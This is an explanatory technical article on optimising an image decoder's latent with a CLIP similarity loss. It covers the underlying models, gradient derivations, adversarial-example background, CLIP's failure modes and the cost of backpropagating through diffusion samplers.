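# Optimising an input through a frozen decoder with CLIP similarity as the loss, and its use as an attack

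## Background on CLIP, image decoders and adversarial examples

Optimising an input through a frozen decoder can make or alter an image without training any network. The method uses two pretrained networks. The decoder turns a compact code, called the latent, into an image, and CLIP, a model from OpenAI, scores how well an image matches a sentence. Both networks are frozen, meaning their weights stay fixed, and only the latent changes.

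Suppose the latent decodes to a photograph of a cat and the chosen sentence is "a photo of a tiger". CLIP turns the picture and the sentence each into a vector called an embedding. The cosine of the angle between the two embeddings is their cosine similarity, and the semantic loss is one minus that cosine. Every operation between the latent and the loss has a derivative, or a usable approximation of one, so a program can calculate how the loss would change if each number in the latent increased slightly. The program shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss, decodes again, and repeats. After a few hundred rounds, the decoder's output shows a tiger, often in much the same pose as the cat.

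*Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (Xi and Zhu, 2025) uses the cat and the tiger to illustrate an attack in which an intruder on a wireless link alters the latent on its way to the receiver, whose decoder then produces an image of the wrong animal. People had been using the same optimisation loop since 2021 to make pictures from text prompts.

### CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) has an image encoder and a text encoder, which share no weights; only their outputs are compared. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a 12-layer transformer with about 63 million parameters. Both encoders output a single vector of the same length, between 512 and 1,024 numbers depending on the version. Most versions accept images of 224 by 224 pixels,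 so a larger image from a decoder has to be scaled down before CLIP can score it.

OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images with their captions from the internet. The announcement, OpenAI's *CLIP*, describes the task as a matching game: given an image, pick out the text that really accompanied it from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. In each round of training the encoders process a batch of image–caption pairs, and the program fills a table with the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The loss for image $i$ is

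$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how heavily the loss weighs small differences in similarity. A matching term runs over the images for each text. Training lowers both, which pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. That is the "contrastive" part. The objective only ever ranks captions against one another, so it doesn't require a good match to have a cosine near 1.

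To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose sentence scores higher. This requires no further training, and CLIP is useful as a loss for the same reason that it can score arbitrary sentences. However, OpenAI found that CLIP was only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects and at judging how close the nearest car is in a photo, and that it was sensitive to the wording of the class sentences. A loss built on CLIP should therefore be a decent guide to whether a picture contains a tiger, but a poor guide to whether it contains exactly four tigers.

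### What a decoder does

The loop can use almost any network that maps a latent to an image, as long as gradients can pass back through it. The form of the latent varies between decoders, and it considerably affects what the optimisation finds.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the decoder is called the generator. It takes a vector of random noise and outputs an image. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trains it against a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The discriminator learns to distinguish training images from generated ones, while the generator learns to make it err. After training, the generator is used alone, with the noise vector as its latent. The basic design has no encoder, so starting from a particular photograph requires first searching for a noise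 vector that reproduces it.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), the design that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, does come with an encoder. For a given image $x$ the encoder typically outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of the latent $z$. Training draws a random $z$ from that distribution, written $q(z|x)$, and decodes it. The objective, whose derivation is in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, and one can write it as

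$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the difference between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior $p(z)$, commonly a standard normal distribution in every coordinate. VAE latents are continuous, and the penalty keeps them close together in one region, so a point between two known latents usually also decodes to something sensible.

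Vector quantisation makes the latent discrete. The version for neural networks comes from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, whose model keeps a codebook, a learned list of vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. The encoder outputs a vector $z_e$, and the quantiser replaces it with the nearest entry:

$$z_q = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \|z_e - e_j\|_2$$

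The decoder receives only $z_q$, so storing or sending the index $k$ is enough. In one experiment, the researchers reduced colour images of 128 by 128 pixels to a 32 by 32 grid of indices into a 512-entry codebook. This cut the number of bits by a factor of about 43, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

Quantisation has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to $z_e$ nearly always leaves the nearest codebook entry the same. To train the encoder anyway, Van den Oord's group used the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output on the backward pass, as if the quantiser had done nothing. This approximation worked well enough to train the model.

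An encoder and decoder of this sort make up an image tokenizer. The best-known one with a two-dimensional grid is VQGAN, from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. They replaced the pixel-by-pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares the features that another network extracts from the original and the copy, and added a discriminator that classifies small patches as real or reconstructed. Both changes keep the output sharp under heavier compression. They usually used a 16 by 16 grid, which gives 256 codes per image, and a codebook of 1,024 entries. Each code corresponds to the image patch at the same position in the grid.

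*An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (Yu, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduces TiTok, which does not arrange its codes in a grid. Its encoder is a vision transformer that takes in the image patches together with 32 extra vectors and keeps only the outputs for those 32. Vector quantisation turns these outputs into the 32 codes that make up the latent. The decoder, another transformer, receives the codes plus a copy of the same placeholder for every patch it must reconstruct. Since no code belongs to a particular patch, codes can represent properties of the whole picture. With a codebook of 4,096 entries, each code takes 12 bits, so a 256 by 256 colour image takes 48 bytes, compared with 196,608 bytes uncompressed.

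When TiTok rebuilds a picture from 48 bytes, most of the detail must come from the decoder's weights. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) consider the extreme case of a tokenizer with a single code per image. Its decoder would have to be an image generator, and a randomly chosen code would produce a picture. They also tried a simple edit on TiTok's real codes, copying one code from a reference image into another image. This could transfer the background blur or the lighting, even between unrelated subjects, but pose transferred much less reliably. If the codes had been arranged in a grid, the same edit would have changed only one patch.

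### Changing the input instead of the weights

Ordinary training is gradient descent on weights. A program computes a loss $\mathcal{L}$ over many examples, works out its derivative with respect to each weight in $\theta$, and takes a small step downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The loop swaps the roles. The weights are constants, the latent $z$ is the variable, and the update becomes

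$$z \leftarrow z - \eta \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$$

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backwards through a network layer by layer, so it can compute gradients with respect to the input as easily as with respect to the weights.

Unlike training, which produces a network that works on new inputs, the loop produces one latent for one sentence and has to start from scratch for the next picture. It also takes correspondingly less compute. OpenAI's best CLIP model took two weeks to train on 256 GPUs, while Lao Beyer and colleagues ran 300 rounds of the loop on one image in seven seconds on a single GPU.

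### Adversarial examples

Gradient steps on an input were already familiar in security research before CLIP existed. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. In the standard setting the input is an image, the model is a classifier, and the change is too small for a person to notice. The usual way to enforce smallness is a per-pixel budget $\epsilon$, a limit on how far any single pixel may move:

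$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

In a well-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a classifier labelled an image of a panda as a gibbon after a change of $\epsilon = 0.007$ in its pixel values, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose a model multiplies $n$ pixels by weights of average magnitude $m$ and adds up the results. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the total by $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, this increase grows with $n$, so in an image with many thousands of pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a large shift. Deep networks aren't linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same thing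 to happen.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) turns this into an attack with one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the gradient's sign. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the form that aims at a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, t)\right)$$

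Without a target, the attacker uses the true label and changes the minus sign to a plus. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as the same method repeated over many steps, with a projection that brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. FGSM is fast but less precise, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and taking several smaller steps within the same budget gives better results.

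Both methods need the model's gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute those gradients directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have this access, so they build the example against another model and rely on the target making the same mistake. Transfer attacks can succeed, but less often than white-box attacks. In the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, white-box FGSM examples fooled a network 89.4% of the time, while examples built against a related network trained on adversarial examples fooled the original network 40.9% of the time.

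The CLIP loop requires white-box access to both of its networks, since the gradient has to pass through the decoder and CLIP's image encoder. It sets no limit on how much the pixels can change, so a cat can visibly become a tiger. The result transfers if it also looks like a tiger to a person, or to a model that was not used in the optimisation. Lao Beyer et al. acknowledge that their procedure "resembles an adversarial attack on the CLIP model", so they also scored their images with SigLIP, a separate image–text model.

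### History

Optimising an image against a frozen network predates CLIP. DeepDream, which Google engineers published in 2015, took gradient steps on the pixels of a photograph to strengthen the response of a chosen layer in a classifier. Feature visualisation used similar steps to find the image that most strongly activates a single unit, to study what the unit detects. Both methods could only target quantities inside the network. CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, made any English sentence a possible target, and early that year Ryan Murdock's BigSleep coupled it to a GAN called BigGAN. VQGAN-CLIP, which optimises VQGAN's latent in the same way, was public from April 2021. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) was published after artists and companies had already adopted the method. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, then replaced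 this kind of optimisation as the usual way to make pictures from text. Interest in it returned in 2025, when Lao Beyer's group showed that optimising TiTok's 32 codes was enough to edit and generate images without a separate generative model. In December of that year Xi and Zhu proposed the method as an attack on transmitted latents. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, which appeared in May 2026, describes a related attack on models that map the road for vehicles. It uses a CLIP-based loss to steer its latent changes towards conditions that an attacker could reproduce on a real street.

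## How CLIP similarity becomes a loss with a gradient

Write $e_x$ for CLIP's embedding of the decoded image $x$ and $e_t$ for its embedding of the target sentence. The program computes $e_x$ afresh in each round of the loop, but $e_t$ only once, before the first round. The semantic loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos(e_x, e_t) = 1 - \frac{e_x \cdot e_t}{\|e_x\|\,\|e_t\|}$$

The loss is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The gradient of the cosine with respect to $e_x$ gives the direction in which to move $e_x$ to lower the loss. Backpropagation then carries this gradient through the image encoder and the decoder to the latent.

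### Deriving the gradient

Write $u_x$ and $u_t$ for the two embeddings scaled to length 1, and $c$ for their cosine. Only $e_x$ varies, so

$$c = \frac{u_t \cdot e_x}{\|e_x\|}$$

The numerator has gradient $u_t$, and the length $\|e_x\|$ has gradient $u_x$. The quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_{e_x} c = \frac{u_t}{\|e_x\|} - \frac{(u_t \cdot e_x)\,u_x}{\|e_x\|^2} = \frac{u_t - c\,u_x}{\|e_x\|}$$

The gradient of the loss is the same vector with the opposite sign, so gradient descent on $\mathcal{L}$ moves $e_x$ along $u_t - c\,u_x$. This is the text direction minus its component along the image embedding, so it is orthogonal to $e_x$, since $u_x \cdot (u_t - c\,u_x) = c - c = 0$. Its squared length is $1 - c^2$, so if $\varphi$ is the angle between the embeddings, the gradient has length $\sin\varphi / \|e_x\|$. The gradient vanishes at perfect alignment and shrinks as the image embedding gets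 longer.

The loss uses the cosine instead of the plain dot product $e_x \cdot e_t$ because the cosine's gradient with respect to $e_x$ is orthogonal to $e_x$. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) points out that the gradient of a dot-product loss can change both the direction and the length of an embedding. An optimiser could then improve the score by making $e_x$ longer, without turning it towards the text.

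Take $e_x = (3, 4)$ and $e_t = (1, 0)$. The image embedding has length 5, so $u_x = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the cosine is 0.6. The gradient is

$$\frac{(1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8)}{5} = \frac{(0.64, -0.48)}{5} = (0.128, -0.096)$$

With a step size of 1, moving along the gradient (0.128, −0.096) takes the embedding from (3, 4) to (3.128, 3.904) and raises the cosine from 0.6 to about 0.625. If the embedding is ten times longer, (30, 40), the cosine is still 0.6, but the gradient is (0.0128, −0.0096), a tenth as large. The same step size then raises the cosine by only about 0.00026, roughly a hundredth of the earlier gain, because the embedding moves a tenth as far and the same movement turns a longer vector through a smaller angle.

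Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, prove this quadratic slowdown for networks that train on cosine similarity. They also prove that a step along the gradient never shortens the embedding. In the example, its length grows from 5 to about 5.003 because the step is at right angles to it. The gradient's dependence on length carries over to the loop, but the second result doesn't directly, because the program updates the latent and the resulting change in $e_x$ depends on the two frozen networks. In two image models with cosine-based training, they found shorter embeddings for images unlike the training data. If CLIP behaves the same way, a strange-looking decoded image would get somewhat larger gradients than an ordinary photograph.

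### Variants of the loss

Crowson and colleagues used the squared spherical distance in VQGAN-CLIP. On a sphere of radius 1, the distance between two points along the surface is the angle $\varphi$ between them, so this loss is $\varphi^2$. The semantic loss $1 - \cos\varphi$ is half the squared straight-line distance between the same points. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the spherical one has length $2\varphi/\|e_x\|$ and the semantic one has length $\sin\varphi/\|e_x\|$. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, observed cosines from roughly 0 to 0.4 for images and captions. Over that range the spherical gradient is between 2.5 and 3.1 times as long, so for a single image and a single prompt, choosing between the two losses is close to choosing a step size. The choice matters slightly more when the program averages the loss over augmented copies of the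 image, because $\varphi^2$ gives the worst-fitting copies a bit more weight.

A user may also want several prompts at once. Crowson's group added up the losses for each. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, whose method optimises pixels at many resolutions and has no decoder, used a weighted sum of cosines:

$$\sum_i w_i \cos(e_x, e_i)$$

Since $e_x$ is the same in every term, this sum equals the cosine between $e_x$ and the single vector $\sum_i w_i u_i$, multiplied by a constant. Several prompts therefore amount to one target, which need not correspond to any sentence. Weights can also be negative. Fort and Whitaker gave "multiple exposure" a weight of −0.3 to stop the optimiser from stacking several pictures, and "Optical Character Recognition" −0.3 or −0.6 to keep written words out of the image. A negative weight applies the negation arithmetically, outside the text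 encoder. Writing "without any text" into the main prompt would work less well, because CLIP handles negation unreliably, as *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes in its review of earlier tests.

An ensemble adds up the scores from several CLIP models. Their embeddings are in unrelated spaces, so the program can't merge them into one target vector as it can with prompts, but it can average the gradients once they reach the image. The idea is that a pattern that exploits a quirk of one model is less likely to work on all of them. Fort and Whitaker averaged over OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and two versions that others had trained on different data. The ensemble was only marginally better than a single model, which was enough. They also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at guiding image generation, but could not identify why.

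The last variant is a contrastive cross-entropy, which is CLIP's own training loss with a fixed list of candidate texts in place of the batch. Draganov et al. show that the gradient of such a loss is still orthogonal to $e_x$ and still shrinks as $e_x$ gets longer, but its direction is different. With two candidates, "a photo of a tiger" and "a photo of a cat", the gradient is proportional to the gradient of $c_{cat} - c_{tiger}$, the difference between the image's cosines with the two sentences, so each step moves the image towards the tiger sentence and away from the cat sentence. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.05 for the tiger already gives it a probability above 99%, and the factor multiplying the gradient of that difference is then about 75 times smaller than when the two cosines were equal. This is enough for an attacker who only needs a classifier to pick "tiger",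 but probably not for someone who wants a convincing tiger, and the gradient of the plain cosine stays strong for longer.

### What a score of 0.3 means

Images and texts that match well have a CLIP cosine similarity of only around 0.3, according to *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), so a good photograph of a tiger would have a semantic loss near 0.7. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine with the ViT-B/32 version, and they multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread it over the range from 0 to 1.

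CLIP's image embeddings all lie in one narrow region of the unit sphere and its text embeddings in another. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named this separation the modality gap. Because of it, a photograph is typically closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption. On captioned photographs from COCO, a standard dataset, the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. Two random photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, and two random captions 0.51.

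The cause of the gap is still disputed. Liang and colleagues proposed a two-part explanation. An encoder with random weights already confines its outputs to a narrow cone, and different random weights give different cones. Contrastive training then doesn't bring the cones together. When they shifted CLIP's finished embeddings to close the gap, the training loss rose, though not at higher temperatures. They also nearly closed the gap, to 0.04, before training a model, and it widened to 0.75 during training.

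That last result suggests that training causes most of the gap, and later experiments suggest the same. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the other suspected causes in a simulation, found that the gap remained after training, and suggested calling it a "contrastive gap". Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed both images of handwritten digits, so there was only one modality and no initial separation. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost immediately. The loss penalises closeness between mismatched pairs, and two independent encoders can reduce that penalty by moving their entire sets of embeddings apart.

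Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain why the gap does not close afterwards. The contrastive loss is already near zero once every image is closer to its own caption than to any other caption, and vice versa, even if a constant offset separates all the images from all the captions. They prove that, under certain conditions, training that starts from two tight, separate clusters ends with such an offset, at right angles to the directions in which the embeddings differ from one another. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists insufficient training and biased information in the training data among the rival causes others have proposed. Neither alone could explain a gap between two encoders given the same digits.

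A constant offset between image and text embeddings does little harm when CLIP ranks captions, since it affects them all alike. It causes more trouble in the optimisation loop, because the gradient points towards the text embedding, and so partly across the gap into a region where ordinary photographs don't have their embeddings. The CLIPMasterPrints paper tries to exploit this by searching for single images that score highly against many captions at once. The two-candidate cross-entropy should be less affected, because subtracting one text vector from another cancels the offset that all texts share.

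A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline. Suppose the optimised picture scores 0.28 with "a photo of a tiger". If the original cat scored 0.19 and real photographs of tigers score about 0.27, the optimisation has gone as far as it usefully can, and any further rise is suspect. If the cat already scored 0.26, the optimisation has achieved very little. The baseline has to come from the same version of CLIP and use the same wording. Chowers and colleagues show an image that CLIP correctly labels as a dog when the captions begin "a photo of a", but mislabels as a frog when they begin "photograph of the". Changing the template can reduce such models' accuracy by more than 6%.

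### High scores for the wrong image

For ordinary pictures and captions, the score is a fairly good guide to how well the two match. Hessel and colleagues found that it agreed with expert ratings of captions better than earlier metrics that compare a caption with human-written ones. In their tests, a true caption scored higher than a copy with one noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", 87.2% of the time. But the optimisation loop searches for any picture that raises the score, ordinary or not, so it tends to find cases where the score is wrong.

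Such cases arise partly because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers and the ViT-B/32 embedding has only 512, so a huge number of images must share nearly the same embedding. Fort and Whitaker point out that these include both recognisable pictures and noise. *Unaligning Everything* (2024) used gradient steps on images to match their embeddings to those of arbitrary texts, with no noticeable change to the images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) optimised images to match the embedding of a given photograph. Standard CLIP gave uninterpretable results, while a CLIP model trained against adversarial examples gave quite accurate versions of the photograph, including small details such as text. When the optimisation runs through a decoder, the decoder limits which of the many matching images the optimiser can reach.

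An image can also get a high score by containing written words, because CLIP learned to read from web images, many of which contain text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which CLIP classifies a cat with the word "Goose" across it as a goose. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The models had to choose between the object's name and the word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the word covered up.

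| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Computer-drawn word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-L/14, trained on CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 did worse than a coin toss. The second row has the same architecture but different training data, so architecture alone doesn't explain the weakness. In the optimisation loop, the optimiser could exploit this weakness by writing "tiger" in the picture instead of drawing one, which Fort and Whitaker's negative prompt was meant to prevent. Liu's group offers a more direct remedy. They traced the reading of written words to particular attention heads, the units in a transformer that control which patches are combined, and turned those heads' attention away from the patches. This improved accuracy under such attacks by up to 46.9% and reduced it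 on ordinary images by at most 1%. They tested the change on classification. A loss built on the altered encoder should also reward written words less, though an optimiser with access to its gradients might find a way around the change.

CLIP is also weak on how the things in a sentence relate to each other. The Winoground test uses pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, each with its own image. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* reports that CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance on this test. *BindCLIP* (2026) finds that CLIP's score barely separates two captions that differ only in a relation or a swap of two attributes.

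*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) adds one plausible but false detail to a short, correct description of a photograph, which ought to lower the CLIP score. On COCO photographs, CLIP scored the correct short description higher in only 34.0% of cases, and in 27.8% when the false detail was a relation. Chance would give 50%. The test changes the text and keeps the image fixed, whereas the optimisation loop changes the image and keeps the text fixed, but both use the same score. If a false relation does not lower the score, the gradient will do little to correct it. With "a tiger to the left of a cat" as the target, the loop should produce a tiger and a cat in whatever arrangement is easiest to reach.

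Further training helps with this but doesn't solve it. Kargi and colleagues trained CLIP to tell correct parts of a caption from slightly altered ones, and their model scored 76.4% on the same test. It still outputs one vector per image and per text, so it could replace CLIP in the semantic loss without any other change. On a wider set of similar tests it averaged 57.8%, 5.8 points better than CLIP.

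Relations are only part of the problem. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) split long captions into single statements and tested models on each one. The models did better than on the full captions, but difficulty in combining the parts explained only part of the decline. Models got worse at recognising objects mainly as the number of objects in the caption grew, and the same was true of attributes and relations. The pattern also held for models outside the CLIP family and for models specially trained on such captions. The test included SigLIP 2, the successor to the model Lao Beyer and colleagues used to check their images. A second scorer of this type can expose an image that fools only CLIP, but it is much less useful against mistakes that both models make. Short targets with one main object, such as "a photo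 of a tiger", avoid most of these problems.

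## How the gradient passes through a frozen decoder

Each round of the loop has a forward half, which computes the semantic loss for the current latent, and a backward half, which computes how to change the latent. The forward half has four steps:

1. The decoder turns the latent $z$ into an image $x$.
2. The program resizes the image to the size CLIP accepts and normalises its colours, by subtracting a fixed number from each colour channel and dividing by another.
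3. CLIP's image encoder turns the result into the embedding $e_x$.
4. The program compares $e_x$ with the stored text embedding $e_t$ and computes the loss.

The backward pass goes through the same steps in reverse, from the gradient with respect to $e_x$ to the gradient with respect to $z$. The optimiser then changes only $z$.

The gradient can pass through resizing. Each pixel of the smaller image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the larger one, so its gradient goes back to those pixels with the same weights. If the decoder's image is much larger than CLIP's input, the fine detail that averaging removes gets almost no gradient.

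### The decoder's Jacobian

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the decoded image. The decoder's Jacobian $J$ is a table of derivatives whose entry $J_{ij} = \partial x_i / \partial z_j$ gives the change in pixel $i$ per unit of change in latent number $j$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = J^\top g$$

Backpropagation computes this product without ever building $J$, which would have hundreds of thousands of rows. A gradient step changes the latent by $-\eta J^\top g$, and if the step is small, the image changes by $J$ times that:

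$$\Delta x \approx -\eta\, J J^\top g$$

Gradient descent directly on the pixels would change them by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the pixel gradient. Optimising the decoder's input instead changes the pixels by approximately $-\eta JJ^\top g$, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. The factor $JJ^\top$ strengthens some image changes and weakens others.

In a simple example, a decoder produces two pixels, $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = 0.1\,z_2$, with gains of 1 and 0.1. If the pixel gradient is (1, 1), darkening either pixel would lower the loss equally fast. The latent gradient is then (1, 0.1), so a step size of 0.5 changes the latent by (−0.5, −0.05) and the pixels by (−0.5, −0.005). The second pixel changes by only a hundredth as much as the first, even though their gradients are equal, because the gain of 0.1 applies once on the way back through the decoder and again on the way forward.

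In a real decoder, the gains belong to patterns spread over the whole image. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular image patterns $u_i$, each with a matching latent direction and a gain $\sigma_i$. Moving the latent one unit in that direction adds $\sigma_i u_i$ to the image, and

$$J J^\top g = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(u_i \cdot g)\,u_i$$

so each pattern's share of the gradient gets multiplied by its squared gain. There can't be more patterns than there are numbers in the latent. With a latent of 256 numbers, at most 256 patterns get through, and the rest of the pixel gradient has no effect in that round.

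Multiplying a gradient by a matrix to make a problem easier is called preconditioning. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) points out that this is equivalent to optimising a different set of variables, and uses the equivalence to explain why the same loss can give very different images when the variables change. The article also mentions that a change of variables affects which of the loss's many local minima the optimiser is likely to reach, and that some sets of variables can't produce every image, both of which apply to decoders.

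The squared gain is exact for plain gradient descent. VQGAN-CLIP and Lao Beyer's loop both use Adam, an optimiser that divides each latent number's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. In the two-pixel example, Adam would at first move both latent numbers equally far, so the pixel changes would be in the ratio 1 to 0.1. Individual latent numbers rarely align this closely with the high-gain and low-gain directions in a real decoder, so Adam evens out less of the difference.

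The gains of real decoders differ far more than those in the example. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) computed the squared gains of several GANs at randomly chosen latents. It measured image change with LPIPS, a distance that compares features from an image-recognition network and approximates human judgements of similarity. The squared gains spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, and a few directions accounted for most of the change. In BigGAN's noise space, the highest-gain directions changed which way the head faced and how large and close the subject was, while lower-gain directions changed the background or the shading. More than half of viewers saw no change when the latent moved along the lowest-gain directions.

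The high-gain directions were also similar throughout a latent space. In BigGAN, the squared gains at one point predicted those at another with an average correlation of 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. The optimisation loop should therefore favour the same kinds of change throughout a run.

*Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (2018) summarises the imbalance with the condition number of $J^\top J$, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The eigenvalues are the squared gains, so the two-pixel decoder has a condition number of 100. BigGAN's squared gains span more than six orders of magnitude, so its condition number would be above a million. GANs trained with a method that limits their gains had lower condition numbers and performed well more consistently.

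Low gain slows the growth of a pattern, but the pattern can still appear if CLIP's gradient along it is very large or the loop runs for long enough. Even a pattern with zero gain may become reachable later, because $J$ changes as the latent moves.

### GAN latents

BigSleep, which was early in combining CLIP with BigGAN, optimises both the generator's noise vector and the numbers that set its mix of object classes, so it can blend classes that BigGAN was trained on only separately.

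StyleCLIP (Patashnik et al., 2021) edits photographs using StyleGAN, a GAN best known for generating faces. Its optimisation method starts from a latent that reproduces the photograph and adds two terms to the CLIP loss. The first penalises distance from the starting latent, so its gradient doesn't pass through the generator. The second uses a face-recognition network to compare the edited face with the original, and its gradient passes back through the generator along with CLIP's.

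StyleGAN first converts its noise vector into an intermediate latent, and StyleCLIP optimises an extended version of that latent. Wang and Ponce's measurements suggest that this is a good choice. The squared gains at different random points correlated at 0.87 to 0.89 in the intermediate space, but only 0.64 to 0.73 in the noise space. A direction that produces a large change at the start is therefore more likely to keep doing so in the intermediate space as the latent moves, though Wang and Ponce didn't test this with a CLIP loss.

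### The first noise of a diffusion model

A diffusion model can play the part of the decoder too. With a sampler that adds no further randomness, the noise it starts from determines the final image, so this first noise can serve as the latent. The difficulty is the number of steps. Write $y_T$ for the first noise and $y_0$ for the clean result, which in most current models still has to go through a VAE decoder. At each step a network predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta(y_t)$, and a fixed formula $F$ combines this prediction with $y_t$ to give $y_{t-1}$. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write out the derivative of one step, which is

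$$A_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_t} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \epsilon}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial y_t}$$

The last factor requires a backward pass through the entire denoising network. The Jacobian of the whole chain is the product $J_D A_1 A_2 \cdots A_T$, where $J_D$ is the Jacobian of the VAE decoder.

Gains multiply along such a product, so if each of 50 steps had a gain of 0.9 for some pattern, the total gain would be about 0.005, and with a gain of 1.1 per step it would be about 117. *CARINOX* (2025) cites these vanishing and exploding gradients as a reason to use one-step generators. Memory is also a problem, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer at every step. In the memory breakdown in *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026), the memory for these results grows in proportion to the number of steps.

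Wallace, Gokul and colleagues reported in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) that the straightforward approach needed close to a terabyte of memory for 50 steps of a leading model. Their method, DOODL, avoids this with a sampler that alternately updates two copies of the noisy image, each from the other, so that the program can undo every step exactly. On the backward pass, the program recomputes each intermediate state from the one that followed it, so memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. After each optimisation update, it also rescales the noise to its original length, because the model was trained on noise whose length hardly varies. The method is still slow. On an A100 GPU, one round takes 45 seconds, compared with 6 seconds to generate an ordinary image, so the usual 10 to 50 rounds take 7.5 to 38 minutes.

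Backpropagating through only the last few steps saves memory. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) does this to fine-tune the weights of a video model. Going from one step to four raised peak memory from 56 to 75 GB and the overall quality score from 53.2 to 55.4, with each extra step improving the score by less. The method doesn't help when optimising the initial noise, because the gradient has to pass back through every step to reach it.

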